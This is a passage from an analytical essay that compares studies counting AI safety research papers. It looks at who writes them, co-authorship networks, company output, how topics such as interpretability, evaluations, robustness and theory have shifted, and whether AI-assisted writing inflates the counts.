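If people outside dedicated safety organisations write many of the additional papers, that affects topics as well as totals. The mix of topics can change because established groups take up new subjects, or because people with other interests join the field and outnumber them. If newcomers write a fraction w of the papers, a topic's overall share is

share = w × (share among newcomers) + (1 − w) × (share among established groups).

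The AI Safety Research Tracker found no link to a safety organisation or funder for 44% of safety papers in 2019 and 84% in 2026. If newcomers wrote these papers and established groups wrote the rest, interpretability's share of all papers could fall even though nobody changed subject. For example, if established groups always devoted 50% of their papers to interpretability and newcomers always devoted 25%, its share would fall from 39% to 29%. The 50% and 25% are invented for illustration.

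### Links to safety organisations and funders

The Tracker's researchers looked for these links in the full text of each safety paper:

1. They drew up a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders.
2. They searched for the listed names on each paper's first page and in its acknowledgments.
3. A language model checked every match and decided whether it was an affiliation, an acknowledgment or a passing mention.
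4. The model also picked the organisation that had led the work. A company qualified only if its own authors had led the paper. A fellowship programme such as MATS, which places new researchers with experienced mentors, qualified even if it appeared only in the acknowledgments.

Safety papers with an identified link rose from 5 of 9 in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. Those without one rose from 4 to 804 and account for 85% of the increase. These counts exclude 45 papers from 2026 that could not be retrieved.

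Nine papers are a poor baseline because the 95% Wilson interval for 5 out of 9 runs from 27% to 81%. The Tracker's totals provide a better one. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers from all years had a link, which leaves a linked share of about a third for 2020–2025. If these figures all use the same definition, the linked share halved in 2026, whereas the researchers describe it as "slightly shrinking".

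The number of links is a lower bound, because the search covered only listed names and could miss a credit in an appendix. The researchers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only from 150 to about 167. Linked papers would account for half of the increase since 2019 only if the search had missed more than two-thirds of the links in 2026.

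The choice of which organisations to list is a bigger problem. If the list favours older organisations, the share of papers linked to it will fall as new ones appear. The rapid growth that ETO found in China would also count as outside growth unless the list includes Chinese institutes.

A link also doesn't show that the authors are established safety researchers. The list includes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Mila, a large AI institute in Montreal, and many people at all three work on other subjects. A student who enters the field through MATS counts as linked, as does an academic whose first safety grant comes from Open Philanthropy, which 120 of the papers credit as a funder. But a professor who has studied adversarial examples for a decade without money from a listed funder counts as an outsider. The Tracker therefore gives good evidence that most of the growth came from outside the listed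 organizations, and weaker evidence that it came from people new to the subject.

MATS led the most papers (48), followed by Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). Mila's figure is probably too high, because the model labelled non-commercial organisations as leaders too readily. The companies are ahead if we count every paper with at least one author from the organisation, with Google DeepMind on 107, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together, the three companies appear on at most about 10% of the safety papers, because these counts include any shared papers more than once.

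The Tracker's published results give topics and organisations only separately, so they don't show whether outsiders work on different topics. Its public data files cover both for each paper, so someone could make the comparison. The published totals are enough to calculate a minimum for outsiders' share of some topics. Alignment training, adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards together have 1,240 papers. Even if all 600 or so linked papers were on these four topics, about 640 would have no known link. People outside the listed institutions therefore wrote roughly half or more of the work on attacks, defences and training, the areas that gained share in *Whose Safety?*. The same calculation is of little use for interpretability, where it guarantees only 57 unlinked papers out of 657.

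### Co-authorship

Records of who writes with whom could show whether newcomers join established researchers or work separately. Roytburg and Miller analysed co-authorship for *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, though their main question was how far safety and ethics researchers work apart. Their filters had left 6,442 papers from 2020–2025, with 20,690 authors. They built the network as follows:

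1. They divided the number of safety keywords in each paper by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. A score of 1 made a paper "pure" safety, 0 made it pure ethics, and anything in between made it mixed.
2. They scored each author in the same way, using all of that person's papers.
3. They dropped everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 authors, and linked any two who had written a paper together.
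4. They calculated homophily, the fraction of links that join two authors of the same category.

Roytburg and Miller found homophily of 83.1%, which they interpret to mean that more than four in five collaborations stay within safety or within ethics. This was significantly higher than in networks where they shuffled the labels or rearranged the links at random.

The 83.1% appears to cover only collaborations between people whose papers are all on safety or all on ethics, which leaves out the mixed authors who make up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' links were to other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' links were to other ethics authors. If there are c links between safety and ethics authors, these percentages imply 2.77c links within safety and 2.14c within ethics. The share of links within either field is then 4.92c ÷ 5.92c, or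 83.1%, which matches the published figure without counting any links to mixed authors.

However, a mixed paper may have little to do with safety. The safety keywords included "testing" and "validation", so one ordinary word could make an ethics paper count as mixed.

The distances between authors also suggest a less complete separation. A chain of at most five co-author links connects 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. Such chains connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

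The network provides very little evidence about newcomers because it excludes authors with only one paper, who make up 78% of the people in the data and include most of those who had just arrived. Of the 9,634 pure safety authors, 8,401 (87%) had only one paper in the corpus. That fits a field with many new or occasional contributors, but the proportion was almost the same in ethics (86%). Some of these people may have left the field, and others had little time to publish again, especially since the corpus lacks the 2025 proceedings of ICML and NeurIPS.

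*What holds AI safety together?*, by social science PhD students at Columbia University, analyses a smaller network built from 200 papers from 2015–2025. The students chose the papers by hand to represent what practitioners see as the field's canon. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers, but universities were more central to the network because the companies collaborated less with others.

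Fewer than 10% of the authors had more than one affiliation across their papers, but they made up over 60% of the top quarter of authors by betweenness, which measures how often someone lies on the shortest path between two others. Most of these authors had changed employer in mid-career, often moving between universities and industry. Some of this pattern is automatic, because people with several papers have more chances both to change affiliation and to connect others. The data also come from a set of well-known papers, which is poor evidence about newcomers.

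A commenter on the project pointed out that fellowship programmes borrow mentors from elsewhere, which complicates any count by institution. MATS alone has contributed to about 185 papers. The students acknowledged that fellows may list the university where they are studying, which would make universities look more central than they are. The Tracker credits such work to the fellowship, so the same paper could count as university research in the students' study and as a safety organisation's research in the Tracker.

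### What AI companies publish

The best way to see whether established groups changed direction would be to follow them over time. The closest evidence is two studies of AI companies.

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), counted safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and looked on arXiv for titles containing certain safety terms. A paper qualified if it was on a company's website or if its first author worked there. They put each of the 80 papers they found into the category that fitted best:

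| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous abilities) | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
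| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% |

The first category includes RLHF and research on scalable oversight, such as debate between models. Those topics make up about 27% of the Tracker's safety papers, so the companies gave them more weight than conference authors did. The companies also gave more weight to evaluations and less to robustness, although Delaney and colleagues suspect that some robustness research stays unpublished because it could help attackers. Theory has no separate category, and the closest is safety by design, which covers formal proofs about a system's behaviour.

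Delaney and colleagues explain this mix partly by commercial incentives. RLHF makes a chatbot more useful as well as less offensive, and the benefits come quickly. Research on power-seeking brings little immediate benefit and could limit what a system can do. They expected research on model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists or universities supported it.

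The data are incomplete. IAPS first reported 61 papers, but its researchers later corrected a coding error that had excluded relevant work. The text of the corrected study still lists 12 of 17 interpretability papers as Anthropic's, while its table lists 19. One reader also reported that the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability. The researchers replied that most of the missing papers had matched neither of their searches. They had also accepted each company's own definition of a paper, so Anthropic's lead may partly reflect how it defines one.

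The absence of papers on control is informative despite these gaps. In the 2023 review of research agendas, control was still the project of one non-profit dedicated to safety, Redwood Research, so the topic started there before the three companies had published a paper on it that met the study's criteria.

The second study compares companies with universities. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, a working paper from the Social Science Research Council, started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. A keyword search followed by a language model's judgement left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. A language model then put each into one of eight categories:

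- alignment
- testing and evaluation
- interpretability and transparency
- ethics and bias
- privacy and security
- multi-agent and agentic safety
- policy and governance
- post-deployment risks and model traits, such as persuasiveness

Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors, so a company with two of a paper's four authors received credit for half of it. By this count, the universities produced 438 safety papers and the companies 255. Safety made up 12% of the universities' research on generative AI and about 16% of the companies'.

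The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation. Strauss and colleagues found that both areas grew markedly between 2020–2022 and 2023–2025, and that work on ethics and bias now comes only from universities. This is the most direct evidence that established groups changed their research focus, and it is consistent with the growth of alignment training in conference papers. But testing and evaluation here includes ordinary performance benchmarks, so its growth is weaker evidence of an increase in tests for dangerous capabilities.

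The two groups' data also differ in ways that could affect the comparison. University papers came only from OpenAlex and had to mention a term such as "language model". For Anthropic and OpenAI, Strauss and colleagues included research posts from company websites and reused the papers that Delaney and colleagues had collected, so the agreement between the two company studies is not fully independent.

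Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers, including those outside safety, for words related to the risks of AI products in use. The last two columns of this table adjust for how much each group published.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers | Companies, per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
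| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Behaviour (flattery, persuasion, addiction) | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Commercial uses | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect these subjects, which account for 4% of company papers. But the subjects account for only 6% of university papers, and the difference comes mainly from medicine, misinformation and finance. Relative to their total output, companies published twice as much on accuracy as universities did. Only 18% of the papers on finance and 26% of those on medicine count as safety research.

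Published papers may also give a poor picture of what companies study. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that published research on generative AI fell between 2023 and 2024, especially at Google DeepMind. They cite a Financial Times report that the company was slowing publication to protect its competitive position. Missing records for recent years could account for some of the drop. But if companies are holding back more research, outsiders' share of published papers will rise even if companies do as much safety work as before.

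Outsiders may still take their topics from the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for their safety research than any of the six universities, and Strauss and colleagues believe the companies now drive the research agenda. If so, newcomers could be writing most of the additional papers on subjects that established groups made popular. Citation totals are weak evidence for this, because many papers that cite a company's work on RLHF are not about safety.

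## Where the counts agree and disagree, topic by topic

ETO estimates that safety makes up 2% of AI research, while *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* puts it at 8.3% of the papers that ICLR and ICML accepted in 2026. The difference in years more than explains the gap. ETO's figure is an average for 2017–2022, before the rapid growth, and for similar years the conference count gives a smaller share than ETO's.

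| Years | ETO, all AI research | Tracker, main conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 (Tracker: 2019–2022) | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| 2019–2024 | about 3% | 1.9% |
| 2026 | no figure | 8.3% |

The first row uses the article counts behind ETO's estimate, which come to slightly more than 2%.

The conference count's share was almost 12 times as high in 2026 as in 2019–2022. ETO's share for 2019–2022 is about three and a half times the conference count's for the same period, probably because ETO's definition includes work on unwanted bias, explainability and robustness that the Tracker puts in other classes. Definitions can easily make a difference of this size. For 2022, for example, *Brainrot*'s share was about nine times the Tracker's.

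The effect of the denominator is harder to isolate. Adding seven conferences to the Tracker's three barely matters, since *Whose Safety?* reports 6.4% for 2025 and the Tracker reports 6.1%. Counting all published research instead of only conference papers probably matters more. For 2022, *Brainrot* puts safety at 9% of conference papers, and ETO puts it at roughly 3% of AI research generally. But they define safety differently, and nobody seems to have applied the same definition to both sets of papers.

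### The same papers under two definitions

Scope changes the mix of topics as well as the total. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argued that the field is much wider than research on existential risk from advanced AI, and they reviewed 383 papers to support the point. They selected and sorted the papers as follows:

1. They searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word about some stage in a system's life, such as design, training or removal. They finished the search on 1 November 2023, with 2,666 papers.
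2. They added 117 papers by following citations from 11 influential ones.
3. They discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motivation or applied only to one narrow use. They judged titles and abstracts first, then full texts.
4. They read the remaining papers, added their own keywords to each and grouped the papers by the type of risk they addressed.

The table lists the eight types of risk, most common first, with heavily cited examples from the review. The classes in the last column come from applying the published rules of *Whose Safety?* by hand, so they are likely classes rather than labels from that project's data. Most of the examples also predate the project's 2020 starting point.

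| Type of risk | Example | Likely class in *Whose Safety?* |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | A benchmark of how well classifiers cope with corrupted images | Reliability |
| Lack of monitoring | A check on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image behind a prediction | Reliability and explainable AI |
| Lack of monitoring | A way to detect human concepts inside an image network | Borderline: safety or explainable AI |
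| System misspecification | An efficient way to remove training data from a model | Ethics (privacy) |
| Lack of control enforcement | Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback | Safety (alignment training) |
| Unsafe exploration | A benchmark for agents that must learn by trial and error without accidents | General machine learning |
| Adversarial attacks | Training networks to withstand worst-case changes to their inputs | Reliability |
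| Non-stationary distributions | Training networks to work on data from a new source | General machine learning |
| Undesirable behaviour | A theory of agents that accept correction | Safety (agent foundations) |

Only two of the nine types of risk clearly count as safety under the narrower rules. The most common type drops out, so each remaining topic gets a larger share. Corrigibility belongs to the least common type in the broad review, but it would be one of the few topics left under the narrower rules.

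The Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety* gives a definition that is closer to the broad one and would cover the examples about noise, new data and attacks.

The broad review has its own bias toward robustness papers. Its search required some form of "safe", "robust" or "align", which a robustness paper was almost certain to contain but an interpretability paper might not. The review also stops just before the large increase in safety papers at the main conferences.

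### Interpretability

The two conference counts disagree about which topic was largest in 2020. The Tracker ranks adversarial robustness first from 2020 to 2022, while *Whose Safety?* puts interpretability far ahead in 2020, with 55.9% of safety papers. The counts also show different trends for interpretability. In the Tracker, it overtook robustness in 2023 to become the largest topic, while in *Whose Safety?* its share fell to 32.5% in 2025. These trends could both be true, because a topic can overtake another even as its own share of all safety papers falls.

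Both projects have a separate class for explainable AI, so having one can't explain the difference, but the details of the rules might. Silva and Oduro reserve the safety class for work that gives general insight into models. They put methods for explaining a deployed model's outputs under reliability, and explanations meant for the people a decision affects under ethics.

These boundaries split the subject into several pieces. Roytburg and Miller had a single category for explainability, and Silva and Oduro matched 344 of its papers to their own corpus:

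| Class in *Whose Safety?* | Explainability papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and explainable AI | 153 | 44.5% |
| Safety | 66 | 19.2% |
| Ethics | 63 | 18.3% |
| General machine learning | 62 | 18.0% |

A small change to the rule for robustness could also reverse the early ranking. Of the 6,946 papers from 2020, Silva and Oduro counted 19 as interpretability and at most 6 as robustness, because they put attacks on image classifiers in the reliability class. Counting as few as 14 of those attack papers as robustness could have put robustness first, and would have cut interpretability's share from 56% to 40%. The same change would also lower interpretability's 2025 share, so the decline might remain.

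The later figures are easier to reconcile because both sources fit a modest loss of share during rapid growth. The drop in *Whose Safety?* is only 7 percentage points when measured from 2021–2024, and the arXiv ratio fell until 2024. The arXiv ratio partly recovered in 2025, so the latest direction is uncertain.

Counting papers by method instead of main topic makes interpretability slightly larger. Silva and Oduro found that 37.6% of safety papers, or about 820, analyse a model's internal workings, while 761 have interpretability as their main topic. At least 59 papers therefore use such methods to study something else. If this becomes more common, interpretability's share of main topics could fall even as more researchers use its methods.

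### Evaluations

The count for this topic depends more than any other on which categories one includes. The table starts with tests for dangerous capabilities and adds one category at a time.

| What counts as an evaluation | *Whose Safety?* (2,182 papers) | Tracker (2,328 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 (0.5%) | 55 (2.4%) |
| Plus auditing and third-party evaluation | 24 (1.1%) | no category |
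| Plus harm and trustworthiness evaluations | 115 (5.3%) | no category |
| Plus scheming and deception | 129 (5.9%) | 89 (3.8%) |
| Plus red-teaming | 551 (25.3%) | 375 (16.1%) |

The total in *Whose Safety?* grows fiftyfold from the first row to the last, although the corpus stays the same. The row for deception probably adds too many papers, since a paper on deception may propose a defence or an explanation instead of a test.

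Evaluations, including red-teaming, have a similar share in *Whose Safety?* (25%) and the 2025 review of research agendas (24% of outputs), but the mix of work differs. Red-teaming makes up 77% of the evaluation papers in *Whose Safety?*, compared with 31% of the evaluation outputs in the agenda review.

Silva and Oduro put 13 papers on auditing under safety and 178 under ethics. A count limited to safety therefore leaves out 93% of these papers, so anyone measuring how much research examines AI systems from the outside needs both numbers.

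Another problem is that nearly every safety paper tests something. Silva and Oduro found that 93.8% rely on automated metrics, usually benchmark scores. About 1% study people, and 0.8% use evidence from systems already in use. Nearly all safety papers therefore use evaluation as a method, but few have it as their main topic.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,775 papers from two AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers. The safety papers came from the pair's earlier review, from 35 laboratories and other groups, and from some individual researchers. One author read the titles and abstracts in random order and gave each paper up to three detailed categories, so a paper could belong to several topics. The same author labelled each paper once with categories from its own field and once with a combined list. Nobody independently checked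 these labels.

Their scheme spreads evaluations across several categories. Inflated benchmark scores are a risk under "system misspecification", audits belong with governance methods, and red-teaming also comes up under human-AI interaction. One of their examples of benchmark inflation is *Michelangelo*, a test of how well models handle very long texts. *Whose Safety?* would probably classify it as general machine learning. The study found that ethics and safety researchers both worry about poor benchmarks, but ethics researchers concentrate on fairness, and safety researchers on robustness, misuse and uncontrollable capabilities.

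A language model recorded every central risk and remedy in 163 papers that engaged with the other field or combined the two fields' concerns. It found safety evaluation or benchmarking in 88 of them, or 54%. These papers are unusual, since they make up less than 5% of the collection, so the percentage is weak evidence about the field as a whole. But it does illustrate how much larger a topic's share can be when a paper can count toward more than one topic.

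The boundary between safety and ethics may be shifting as well. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured how similar safety and ethics abstracts were in each year and found that safety papers had moved closer to the average ethics paper. But Silva and Oduro found that the share of safety papers mentioning harm to people or social groups hardly changed, at 10.6% in 2020–2022 and 11.3% in 2023–2025. Both results can be true, because the language of safety papers can become more like that of ethics papers without more of them mentioning this specific subject. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that AI writing tools could also be making all papers sound more alike.

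### Robustness

The counts treat older robustness research, on noisy, unfamiliar or altered inputs, very differently from newer work on attacks against language models.

The older work features heavily in *AI Safety for Everyone*. Noise and outliers are its most common type of risk, and adversarial attacks and changing data are separate types. The analysis of terms in the abstracts also produced a separate cluster on adversarial attacks and defences, centred on deep neural networks. *Bridging the Gap* includes about 680 papers on improving robustness, not counting those that engage with the other field. If nearly all of these came from the safety half, they would make up about 40% of it. In each conference count, adversarial robustness and red-teaming together account for only 25% of safety papers.

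The older work seems to have kept growing, but more slowly than other subjects, based on ETO's country figures for adversarial machine learning and Khanbayov and Kurban's keyword counts. It appears to have shrunk only in the United States and Germany.

Research on attacks against language models grew from almost nothing, so the measured growth depends on whether a count also includes older work, such as papers on altered images. Suppose, hypothetically, that researchers published 100 papers on altered images and 5 on attacks against language models in one year, and 120 and 400 five years later. A count of both rises about fivefold, from 105 to 520, while a count of only the language model papers rises eightyfold. *Whose Safety?* includes only papers on language models.

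The change of vocabulary from altered images to jailbreaks may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. If researchers had just moved from one to the other, the number of papers on altered images should have fallen about as fast as the number on jailbreaks rose, but in most countries it grew. None of these studies followed individual researchers from papers on images to papers on language models, which would be necessary to find out how many switched.

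### Theory

The narrow measures of theory agree surprisingly well, even though they come from different kinds of venue.

| Where | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tracker, three conferences | Agent foundations | 1.2% of safety papers |
| *Whose Safety?*, ten conferences | Agent foundations | 1.7% of safety papers |
| 2025 agenda review, papers and posts | Agent foundations | 1.3% of outputs |
| 2025 agenda review, papers and posts | All theory | 8% of outputs |
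| McAleese's list of safety organisations, 2025 | Agent foundations and other theory | 1.9% of staff |
| *Whose Safety?*, ten conferences | Normative and philosophical foundations | 7.4% of ethics papers |

Agent foundations accounts for between 1% and 2% of the work in every count that lists it separately. Conceptual research also appears on the ethics side (last row), where Silva and Oduro found 313 papers on normative and philosophical questions, more than eight times as many as on agent foundations.

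The choice of venues makes some difference. The Tracker found 27 papers on agent foundations in eight years at its three conferences, and *Whose Safety?* found 37 in six years at ten. If both classifiers treated the shared conferences alike, at least 10 of the 37 came from the other seven. A conceptual paper at an AI ethics conference in 2020 drew on Indigenous ways of knowing to discuss control of advanced AI. Silva and Oduro counted it as safety, though not necessarily as agent foundations. The three ethics conferences published only 63 safety papers, but a count that leaves them out will miss work of this kind.

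Similar category names can also cover different research. *A genealogy of AI safety* groups value learning with foundations and strategy, whereas *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* uses "value learning & specification" for a category that includes RLHF. Matching the two schemes by name would count one of the largest empirical topics as theory, making theory appear to grow rapidly.

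The broader studies find theoretical work in both AI safety and AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that safety researchers use mathematics mainly to describe agents, while ethics researchers use it to study explanations and the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Some work that the conference counts exclude from safety would therefore fall under mathematical foundations in their scheme.

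Theory's share has fallen in both the conference data and the agenda reviews, but only the staff figures suggest a clear fall in absolute numbers.

### Direction of change

The table covers the sources that give some indication of change over time. It omits *AI Safety for Everyone* and *Bridging the Gap* because their topic counts combine all years. "Share" means share of safety research unless the row gives another total.

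| Topic and source | Years | Number | Share | Comparable with other conference counts of safety papers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Interpretability** | | | | |
| *Whose Safety?* | 2020–2025 | Up | Down | Yes, but 2020 has only 34 safety papers |
| The Tracker | 2020–2023 | No yearly figures | Overtook robustness | Yes, but the early numbers are small |
| *A genealogy of AI safety* | 2021–2025 | Up | Down until 2024, then up | No: a ratio of two separate searches |
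| Khanbayov and Kurban, "mechanistic interpretability" | 2023–2025 | Up | Up among all papers | No: depends on a recent label |
| McAleese | 2022–2025 | Up | Up | No: counts staff, including everyone at Anthropic |
| **Evaluations** | | | | |
| The Tracker | 2020–2026 | Up from almost none | Up | Only for dangerous capabilities |
| Agenda reviews | 2024–2025 | More entries | Up | No: reviewers split existing entries |
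| Strauss and colleagues | 2020–2025 | Up | Not clear | No: includes ordinary performance tests |
| McAleese | 2022–2025 | Up | Up | No: misses people working on evaluations in 2022 |
| **Robustness** | | | | |
| *Whose Safety?*, with alignment training and evaluations | 2020–2025 | Up | Up | Only partly: leaves out attacks on image classifiers |
| The Tracker | 2020–2023 | No yearly figures | Lost first place | Yes, but red-teaming is separate |
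| ETO, adversarial machine learning | 2019–2024 | Up in five of seven countries | Down among AI articles in six of seven | No: a different total, and jailbreaks may be missing |
| Khanbayov and Kurban, "robustness" | 2017–2025 | Up | Down among all papers | No: covers all machine learning |
| **Theory** | | | | |
| *Whose Safety?*, agent foundations | 2020–2025 | Nearly level | Down | Yes, but the 2020 share rests on six papers |
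| *A genealogy of AI safety*, agent foundations | 2021–2025 | Up from almost none | Not clear | No: the search term is newer than the subject |
| Agenda reviews | 2023–2025 | Level or down | Down | No: counts agendas, whose sizes differ |
| McAleese | 2022–2025 | Down | Down | No: counts staff, and one organisation decides the result |

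## What publication counts cannot show

A topic can lose share because researchers leave it, because other topics grow faster, or because people give the same work a different label. All three can produce exactly the same percentage. Suppose interpretability accounts for 40 of 100 safety papers in one year and its share later falls to 20% (the figures are invented):

| What happened | Interpretability papers | All safety papers | Share | Interpretability papers under the original labelling rules |
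|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Researchers left | 20 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Other topics grew | 40 | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Labels changed | 20 | 100 | 20% | 40 |

The counts for each topic can change just because the labels did, even if researchers are doing the same work as before. For example, 20 papers that look inside models for signs of deception might now count as monitoring.

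Absolute counts can show whether interpretability's share of papers fell simply because other topics grew, but not whether researchers left the field or just relabelled their work. Suppose there were 40 interpretability papers at first. There would still be 40 if other topics had simply grown, but the count could drop to 20 through either departures or relabelling. Applying the same classifier to every year can separate these two cases, because it would find 20 papers if researchers had left and 40 if only the labels had changed. The classifier still needs testing on hand-labelled papers from early and late years, since new vocabulary can cause a classifier with fixed rules to mislabel papers.

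*Whose Safety?* reports that interpretability and agent foundations (which started from only six papers) each made up a smaller share of the total even though their paper counts did not fall, which suggests that other topics grew faster. But a topic's paper count can stay steady even when newcomers have replaced everyone who used to work on it.

Publication counts cannot show whether individual researchers have changed topics. To find out, someone could take everyone who published on a topic in 2020–2021 and classify all their papers from 2022 onwards. Because people enter this group by publishing, it would include many who were unusually productive in those years, and their output would tend to fall afterwards even if nobody changed topics. A second group, chosen in the same way from another topic, would show how large a fall to expect. Researchers who joined a company that publishes little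 would also seem to have left their topic.

### Why timing does not establish cause

Several possible causes of the growth arrived close together: ChatGPT, the first government safety institutes and machine learning's move to language models. The conference counts, with only one figure per year, are too sparse to tell these causes apart.

Even monthly data may not be enough to link a change in publication growth to a particular event. Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, searched arXiv's monthly totals since 2010 for changes in growth rate, without assuming when they happened. When he allowed one change after the pandemic, the best-fitting date was around the turn of 2022–2023, close to ChatGPT's release. When he allowed two, the earlier one fell in mid-2022, before the release, and he could not separate it from the recovery after a pandemic dip.

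He learned more by comparing fields. Papers outside computer science kept growing at about 8% a year from 2022 until late 2025, so the extra growth came from computer science. A similar comparison could test explanations for changes in safety research. For example, if the new institutes caused the growth in papers on evaluations, that growth should be strongest in the countries that have institutes.

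The number of papers on a safety topic should be compared with the number of all papers on language models, to allow for machine learning's move to language models. If papers on language models rise from 1,000 to 4,000 while papers on jailbreaks rise from 50 to 200, jailbreaks make up 5% of language-model research in both years. The increase then comes from the growth of language-model research rather than from growing interest in attacks.

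Khanbayov and Kurban's keyword counts suggested that safety research as a whole grew faster than language-model research, and Contaldi's data also suggest this. ArXiv's categories for AI and language processing grew by 47% and 44% a year, or about threefold over three years, compared with ninefold for the combined safety search in *A genealogy of AI safety*. This probably exaggerates the difference, because the two categories also cover other subjects, which will have grown more slowly than language-model research. Neither comparison covers individual safety topics.

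### Does AI-assisted writing inflate the counts?

Some of the growth may come from people using AI to write more papers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) checked the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints and flagged those with word patterns typical of AI. They dated each author's adoption of AI from their first flagged abstract, and compared adopters with similar authors who had no flagged abstracts. On arXiv, adoption was associated with a 36% increase in output. They excluded the core AI subfields, so the figure doesn't directly apply to safety papers.

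*Scientific production in the era of large language models* dates an author's adoption of AI to their first paper flagged by a detector. *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) showed that this method can produce an apparent increase in output by itself. If a detector flags each paper with probability p, an author who posts n papers in a month has at least one flagged with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which rises with n. The month before the first flag contains no flagged papers by definition, so it tends to be a month of low output, and later months look productive by comparison. When Renault and colleagues replaced the AI detector with a rule that flagged any abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find", output still seemed to rise by about 45%, compared with 43% for their version of the detector.

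The original researchers accepted that this bias exists but disputed its size. In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried several designs that avoid it. In one, they identified adopters from papers posted in 2023 and found that those authors' output was 17% to 25% higher in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022, though this design has no control group. Their most cautious design showed an increase of about 7%. They do not claim that AI caused any of these increases.

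An effect of this size could explain only a small part of the growth in safety papers. If AI had raised every safety author's output by 36% between 2023 and 2025, the Tracker's 7.4-fold increase would still have been 5.4-fold without it. A topic's share would change only if AI raised output more on some topics than on others. Slight evidence from computer science suggests that some authors use AI more than others. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates that AI had modified 22.9% of sentences in abstracts by first authors with at least three preprints a year, and 20.0% in abstracts by those with fewer.

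Newer AI tools may affect publication counts more than earlier ones did. Contaldi found another change in arXiv's growth between December 2025 and February 2026, soon after companies released models that could work on long tasks with little supervision. From December to September, papers outside computer science were 17% above their earlier trend, and mathematics papers were 27% above theirs. The AI and language-processing categories did not exceed their trends. In high-energy physics, yearly growth in theory papers rose from 4% to 22%, while growth in experimental papers slowed.

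If AI tools help most with work done entirely at a desk, theoretical safety papers could multiply while experimental ones do not. Theory's share of safety papers might then rise in 2026 even if no more people worked on it. This is speculative, because Contaldi did not look at safety research separately and could not tell from his data which papers used AI. An AI model also analysed the data and wrote the first draft of his preprint under his direction.

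New arXiv submission rules also complicate later counts. Since 21 January 2026, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, which could reduce papers by newcomers (Library Learning Space, 2026). In October arXiv also limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Contaldi saw no drop in submissions in the first three weeks of that limit.

### Research that the counts miss

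Some omissions affect particular topics more than others. The table gives likely effects, since none of the counts measures them.

| Missing work | Topics likely to look too small | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished company research | Robustness, safeguards, dangerous-capability evaluations | Details could help attackers or competitors |
| Government testing | Evaluations | Institutes test models but may keep the results confidential |
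| Workshop papers | New topics, such as control and model organisms | Researchers often present early results at workshops |
| Rejected papers | Uncertain, but perhaps theory and new topics | Reviewers have fewer standard benchmarks to judge them by |

The gap can be large for a new topic. The Tracker found only 9 papers on control in eight years of conferences, while the 2025 review of research agendas lists 22 outputs on control for a single year.

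Publication counts distort a trend when the share of research that goes unpublished changes. If companies published 80% of their robustness research in 2022 and 40% in 2025, the published count would stay level only if they did twice as much of it. A change in how many papers reviewers reject can have the same effect. Researchers can check this with ICLR's records, which include reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Kusumegi and colleagues used all 7,243 submissions from 2024 to study AI-assisted writing, and someone could sort the same papers by topic and compare acceptance rates.

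### More papers and better research

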